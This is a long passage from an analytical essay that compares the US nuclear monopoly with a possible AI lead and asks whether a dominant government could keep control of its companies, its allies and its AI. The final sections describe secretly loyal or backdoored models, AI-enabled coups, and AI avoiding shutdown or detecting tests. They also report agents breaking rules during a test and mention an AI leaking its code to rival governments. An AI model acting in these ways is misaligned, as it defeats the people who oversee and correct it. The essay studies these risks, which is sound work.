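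Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but left much of the mining and refining to private companies. He added "swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

The most serious difficulty was the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would first have to open its territory to a survey of its uranium. The United States could keep making bombs for much of the process and would hand them over only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the plan to a card game in which the Russians had two cards: American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. They would have to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

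The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have lost its advantage before it could be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret programme. Baruch spent much of the negotiation defending his ban on vetoes, although critics pointed out that a veto would hardly matter, because if a major power broke the treaty, the others could threaten war whatever the Security Council decided.

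In December 1946 ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bomber crews where the Soviet nuclear plants were. Stalin had decided to build a bomb after Hiroshima, and Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials supported the plan only as long as the United States had to give up little. They expected the monopoly to last for years and thought they could stay ahead in any race that followed, so they saw no need to offer better terms. A government that overestimates its lead in AI could make the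 same mistake.

### Threats and the Berlin crisis

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, at first expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. By the end of 1945 he had concluded that it was not helping, and he became more willing to negotiate over international control.

The hardest test came in June 1948, when Soviet forces blocked the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the same type that had bombed Hiroshima, though these could not carry atomic bombs. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

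Many officials in Washington concluded that this mixture of firmness and restraint had worked. The American bomb may well have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the supply planes, but it did not keep him from starting the blockade or prevent the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia four months before that. The monopoly seems to have helped the United States hold what it had, but it did not force the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe.

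### The argument for attacking first

Some people, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, thought the United States should use its monopoly before it ended. The writer James Burnham proposed in 1947 to subvert the Soviet government and to bomb its armed forces if that failed. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its nuclear plants destroyed with atomic bombs.

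The most surprising advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was neither a conservative nor a soldier. He expected the superpowers to go to war eventually, and thought the war would be far worse once both had nuclear weapons. He therefore wanted the United States to threaten war while it alone had the bomb, as part of a plan for world government. After the Soviet Union had its own bombs, he favoured accommodation. Quester, in *Nuclear monopoly*, considers these positions consistent, because an attack could no longer prevent the war Russell feared.

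Historians may underestimate how much support there was for striking first. The idea offended a strong American belief that the country should never start a fight, so military leaders were often "cryptic" when they recommended it, according to Gentile. Quester found few people who argued for it in public.

He also doubts that a preventive war would have solved the problem for good, according to *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of his book. Bombing could have wrecked the Soviet programme, but Soviet scientists would still have known how to start another, and other countries could have started their own. The United States would have had to police them all for decades to keep its monopoly, and an AI leader would have to do the same after a successful attack.

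### Staying ahead with the hydrogen bomb

In January 1950 Truman backed work on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb, and ordered a review of American strategy. The review produced a secret paper, *NSC 68*, which considered war as one of four possible courses but recommended a rapid military build-up.

Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that the build-up had an aggressive purpose, which was to give the United States so large an advantage that it could push Soviet power back without firing a shot. He draws on his earlier article "A 'Wasting Asset'", whose title refers to a nuclear advantage that was bound to lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. The plan to turn this temporary lead into a better position failed partly because the build-up took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman's government was about to leave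 office. Eisenhower's government cut military spending and had settled for a defensive policy by the end of 1954.

The United States had a much larger nuclear arsenal after it lost its monopoly than before. In 1952 it had 841 bombs, while the Soviet Union had perhaps fifty. Soviet bombers could reach most American cities only on one-way missions.

The hydrogen bomb restored the American monopoly only briefly. The United States tested its first in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, but did not test one of comparable design until November 1955. By either date, it had caught up faster than it did with the atomic bomb.

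### Why the United States held back

Historians offer at least five explanations for American restraint. The years after 1949 help in judging them, because several obstacles to an attack shrank and the United States still did not attack.

The shortage of bombs convincingly explains American restraint in 1946 or 1947. Planners also had little idea where to aim, since they did not know where many of the Soviet nuclear plants were. The shortage was over by 1952, so it cannot explain restraint after that.

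American leaders may also have waited because they thought they had plenty of time. Many were so confident of this that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Zaidi and Dafoe think that good intelligence about Soviet progress might have made a strike a realistic option. The announcement in September 1949 that the Soviets had tested a bomb corrected the mistake, but by then any attack risked nuclear retaliation, at least against American allies. Because both changes came at once, this explanation is hard to test. If it is right, the peace depended partly on a mistake, which is worrying.

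Public opinion mattered most just after the Second World War, when voters wanted their soldiers home. Support for preventive war grew noticeably after 1950, and some members of Congress began to discuss it, but neither Truman nor Eisenhower acted on that support.

Fears for western Europe's security continued after the monopoly ended. The Soviet army had 175 divisions after demobilisation, while the Western powers had about 775,000 soldiers in Germany, Austria and the rest of western Europe, not counting Britain. American planners expected a war to leave much of the continent under Soviet occupation for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that such a war would probably have killed millions on the Soviet side and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, though they have no firm source for these figures.

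Quester stresses the moral objection, arguing that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Truman said of preventive war that "you don't prevent anything but peace" (quoted in VPM, 2006). He had ordered the destruction of two Japanese cities, but in a war that Japan had started. His objection was not absolute, though. In a private note of January 1952, during the Korean War, he imagined giving Moscow ten days to accept his terms or lose its cities. Eisenhower wondered in 1953 whether duty to future generations might one day require the United States to choose the best moment for a war, but neither man acted on these thoughts.

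Fear for Europe and moral objections are the explanations for American restraint that best fit the whole period. They reinforced each other, since a war that killed millions of people and lost western Europe would have been wrong and self-defeating.

A government with a large enough AI lead might escape most of these restraints. If it could disarm a rival with few deaths, as in Bostrom's push-button example, the moral objection would be weaker, and its allies would have less to fear from retaliation. A cyberattack would need no mobilisation, so war-weary voters would have less chance to object. The shortage of weapons might outlast the other restraints, since the government would still have to build interceptors and drones. An authoritarian government might never have faced some of these restraints.

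China and Russia can now retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do before 1949. The American government hesitated to put Paris at risk in 1948, and a confrontation with either country today would put American cities such as New York at risk.

### What carries over to AI

Writers on AI mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that states resist giving up sovereignty even when everyone would benefit. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more practical than a single global monopoly on a dangerous technology. The weaker inspection system that followed in 1957 supports this, although it came after the Soviet Union and Britain had acquired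 nuclear weapons.

Zaidi and Dafoe are more encouraged by how far the plan got. Influential Americans seriously considered giving up the monopoly, which would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. But Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, and a world war had just discredited ordinary politics. Governments may have to decide about AI before they see such a clear demonstration of what it can do. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that one different decision or death might have changed the outcome. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

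Gordin sees his story as a discouraging precedent for predicting AGI. American forecasters in the 1940s were studying one rival and a technology whose details they already knew, and they still failed. AGI forecasters do not agree on what AGI is, and the companies that know most about it keep much of their knowledge secret.

The physical bottlenecks are different too. A country short of uranium could search for more, but a country cut off from the machines that make advanced chips would have to learn to build them, so control of chips might last longer than control of uranium did. That control would lose value, though, as AI projects came to need fewer chips.

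The Soviet Union took four years to catch up, whereas Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones. The United States had fewer than twenty bombs for more than half of its monopoly. An AI leader could copy its software at once instead of building its systems one by one, but it might have far less time than Truman did to turn its lead into military power.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the value of staying ahead also differs between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can reliably retaliate, more nuclear weapons add little, so the superpowers could eventually accept a rough balance. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, so a leader might keep racing and a follower might never feel that it had enough.

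Finally, the monopoly involved few actors. The Soviet Union was the only rival with both the motive and the means to build a bomb soon, and the American government owned every American bomb. A president who wanted to copy Truman's offer today would first need control over AI systems that belong to private companies.

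## Whether the dominant government would stay in control at home

A government could lose its hegemony without any rival catching up. The companies that build its AI might refuse to do what the government wants, or a few people inside the country might use the AI to seize power. Voters and allies might abandon the policies that hold rivals back. The AI systems might stop following orders.

### The government and the companies

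Events in 2026 tested how much control the American government has over the private companies that build its AI.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered it removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

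Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that Hegseth had relied on two different laws. A federal judge in California ruled for the company on one designation in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

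The designation punished Anthropic but did not get the Pentagon what it had asked for, Claude without the two limits. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that a department unhappy with the model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But a government that wants to dominate the world through AI can't easily go without one of the best models.

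The government had more success in stopping a release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had described early government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports an analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice.

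These cases suggest that the US government can block a company's sales more easily than it can make the company build something. Blocking sales helps keep AI away from a rival, but a hegemon that wants autonomous weapons or worldwide monitoring also needs a company willing to supply them.

The Chinese Communist Party has a firmer hold on Chinese companies than the US government has on American ones. In late 2020, Jack Ma, a founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Days later, officials stopped a share sale worth more than $34 billion by Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. A Chinese AI company that refused to work for the army would be taking a much greater risk than Anthropic did.

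An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), argues that the United States can beat China at frontier AI but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian system pays "no domestic price" for concentrating power. That overstates China's advantage, since the crackdown on technology companies that followed the Ant case wiped more than a trillion dollars off their market value. But the essay is right that a democracy has more to lose by centralising AI, because whoever runs a centralised programme could turn it against the government.

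### How a small group could seize power

Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI better than top human experts could remove that need, even in an established democracy.

One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. For example, during a crisis an army might hurriedly replace soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody had decided which took priority, the robots might follow an illegal order. A leader with such an army could also start a foreign war without persuading generals or soldiers. Public opinion and moral objections helped to restrain Truman and Eisenhower, but this leader would have much less reason to listen to them. Rivals would have even less reason to believe a promise of restraint. The hegemony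 might last longer, but its allies would depend on a dictator.

The head of an AI company might also order its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then pass this loyalty to the next, until the systems that control weapons shared it. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though such deception is still basic and easy to discover.

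If a hegemon's AI had a hidden loyalty, supplying that AI to allies could spread the loyalty to their armed forces too. Forethought considers company leaders the greatest risk but notes that a foreign adversary might also plant a hidden loyalty. An adversary that succeeded could cripple the hegemon's forces without building comparable AI.

The third danger is that a few people keep the best AI for themselves. They could use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a political takeover, and once AI did most AI research, few others might know how capable it had become. They might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If the country was also far ahead of all others, its new rulers could then control the rest of the world. If the coup led to a civil war instead, the follower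 would gain time while the two sides fought over the data centres.

Amadori and colleagues call a sudden takeover of this kind a "snap coup". In their example, an engineer or hacker puts a backdoor into the AI system and uses it to bypass every political and military authority. Dictatorships would be vulnerable too. A Chinese leader could use loyal AI to free himself from the rest of the party, or a security chief could use it to replace him.

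All three dangers depend on AI far more capable than today's, and the first two also depend on governments or armies having given it important work. Plotters would be at risk too, because they would have to trust the AI completely once they had removed the people who might check it. Forethought accepts that if the AI secretly had its own goals, a coup might succeed only until the AI took power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but not one who wrongly believed the AI was loyal.

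### What the safeguards would cost

Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. Independent auditors would examine each model and the data used to train it, and developers would store a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that others could detect tampering. No single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Several officials might have to approve the use of large groups of weapons, or a different human officer might command each group.

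Armed forces would also buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty in its systems. With one supplier, the chance that someone secretly controls the whole force is 5%. With three independent suppliers that each provide a third, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.7%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%. Using three suppliers is therefore safer only if the other two thirds of the force could stop a compromised third. It would also help much less if all three suppliers used the same company's AI to design their systems, because one hidden loyalty could then spread to all three.

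The safeguards conflict with some of the ways a government might protect its lead. Putting all advanced AI work into one secret project could make theft harder and leave more time for safety, but it might leave nobody outside the project who understands its systems well enough to check them. Forethought therefore advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. It wants developers to share information about their most dangerous models with legislators and auditors, and possibly with allied governments. Giving more people access would also give foreign spies more potential recruits.

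Contracts are another proposed safeguard. Forethought points out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself, so the supplier can forbid uses that might help a coup. This protection can be weak. In the Anthropic dispute, Hegseth could not rewrite the contract, but he could exclude the company that insisted on it and look for a supplier with fewer objections. The words "any lawful use" would also let a government do anything the law did not yet prohibit.

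### Elections and allies

A hegemon that relied on holding rivals back would need its policy to survive changes of government. If each of seven presidential elections had a 10% chance of producing a president who dropped the policy, the policy would have about a 48% chance of surviving all seven. A later president could restore it, but four years without enforcement might be long enough for rivals to catch up if the hegemon were only months ahead.

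Democracies have sometimes kept up restrictions for much longer. From 1949 to 1994, under ten American presidents, the United States and its allies limited sales of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. But the allies had a common enemy, and most of their companies had little business with it. China is a much larger customer, and Washington has already loosened its controls on chip exports.

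CoCom also shows how an ally can weaken a restriction without leaving the group. In the early 1980s, the Norwegian company Kongsberg and a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making submarine propellers. American officials said the equipment helped make Soviet submarines quieter. AI controls would depend even more on partners, above all the Netherlands and Taiwan.

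Allies may also resent depending on the leader. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised to cooperate on atomic research, and each promised not to use the bomb against another country without the other's consent. Three years later Congress passed a law that ended most of this cooperation. Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Forethought suggests that a similar agreement could spread control of AI between countries, but this precedent shows that the stronger partner can withdraw once it no longer needs the weaker one.

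A coalition that had shut its rivals out of AI would face a worse version of this problem, because each member could expect the strongest to shut out the others next, as Davidson's objection about splitting coalitions implies. An ally might keep its own AI programme as insurance. The leader would confirm the ally's fear by trying to shut that programme down, but would face another possible rival if it let the programme continue.

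### Whether a democracy could keep rivals down and remain one

The most ambitious plan for permanent dominance would involve watching for secret AI projects everywhere, including at home. Such surveillance could be abused, as it has been in the United States. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI's secret COINTELPRO programme spied on and disrupted political groups, including parts of the civil rights movement. It ended after burglars stole files from an FBI office and gave them to newspapers. A Senate inquiry later exposed much more, and Congress passed new limits on surveillance in 1978.

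The United States remained a democracy, but it corrected some of the abuse only after the programme had run for 15 years. AI could make such abuse much more widespread, since the FBI could watch only as many people as its agents had time for. AI could also make abuse harder to correct if it replaced officials who might leak information or refuse an order.

*AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on the "narrow corridor" described by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a society stays free because the state is strong enough to govern and the public is strong enough to restrain it. The paper warns that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. The state might become despotic by using AI for surveillance and control, or it might lose its authority to companies and other groups that have powerful AI. A hegemon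 that tightened its hold on AI companies to protect its authority would move closer to despotism.

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy, in which no authority restrains violence, and hierarchy, in which nothing restrains the authority. He thinks that industrial and nuclear technology has extended this problem to the whole world, and he proposes a world government whose members restrain each other. A single state ruling the world would avoid anarchy by imposing the hierarchy that he also wants to prevent.

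Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied these ideas to superintelligence in a 2024 article. They write that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Constitutions work by dividing power, so that a court, a legislature or an army can resist a leader who breaks the rules. If one AI system can defeat all of them together, a constitution may be unable to restrain the people who control that system, and citizens might be able to hope for nothing better than a well-meaning despot.

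The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which the head of a superintelligence project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, decides to seize power. The president sends the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence defeats it. Congress orders DARPA to hand over the system, and DARPA refuses. The essay concludes that the result would by default be a global dictatorship, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state had built the system.

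The example assumes that one project is far ahead of every other in the country and that its AI obeys whoever runs it. If several projects had similar systems, or if the system refused illegal orders, the president and Congress would have a much better chance of resisting a coup. The people who could resist one would therefore need powerful AI of their own. To remain democratic, a dominant country would probably have to divide that AI among them while denying it to every foreign rival, which would be difficult.

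### Losing control of the AI

A government might lose control of its AI even if its members and allies stayed loyal. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many goals can produce the same behaviour. A system might behave well during training because it shares its developers' goals or because behaving well earns rewards. The difference might appear only after the government has put the system in charge of something important.

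Rendall and colleagues explain why a capable AI with the wrong goal could end up in a struggle for power with its overseers. More resources and a better chance of survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so it would have reason to gain power and avoid being shut down, even if it did not hate people. If it were also better than its overseers at planning and persuasion, they might not notice the problem in time or be able to stop it.

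Current AI already shows some of the behaviour behind this concern. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR, an independent evaluator. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test worked, which is far from trying to rule a country, but they broke rules to do better. Leading models can also often detect when developers are testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour when they do. A military system that passed every test might therefore still behave differently in a war.

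Experts disagree about how likely a more serious loss of control is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Rose Hadshar, reviewing the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large threat to human survival or that it posed none. Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine.

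A hegemon would be especially vulnerable to losing control of its AI because it would rely on AI to watch its rivals, defend against their missiles and run much of its economy. If these systems stopped following orders, the government would lose the means to enforce its rules abroad, even if every other country was still years behind. A superintelligence that escaped control could then become the dominant power itself, or what Rendall and colleagues call "the hierarch".

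The government might also lose control gradually. Amadori and colleagues describe how officials could hand over more and more decisions to AI because it made them faster and better, until shutting it down became too disruptive. Ministers would still hold office and sign orders, but they might no longer understand their choices well enough to reject the AI's advice.

A government that feared losing its position might keep using an AI it no longer trusted. If it switched off the AI that watched for hidden projects and guided its missile defences, its rivals could use the time to rebuild. Even a pause for inspection could use up a short lead. But leaving the AI running might make it harder to stop.

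The AI could also help a rival directly. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence trying to avoid shutdown might send copies of its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A weak state with little to lose might accept. The AI could thus give away technology that the leading government had spent decades protecting from spies and smugglers.
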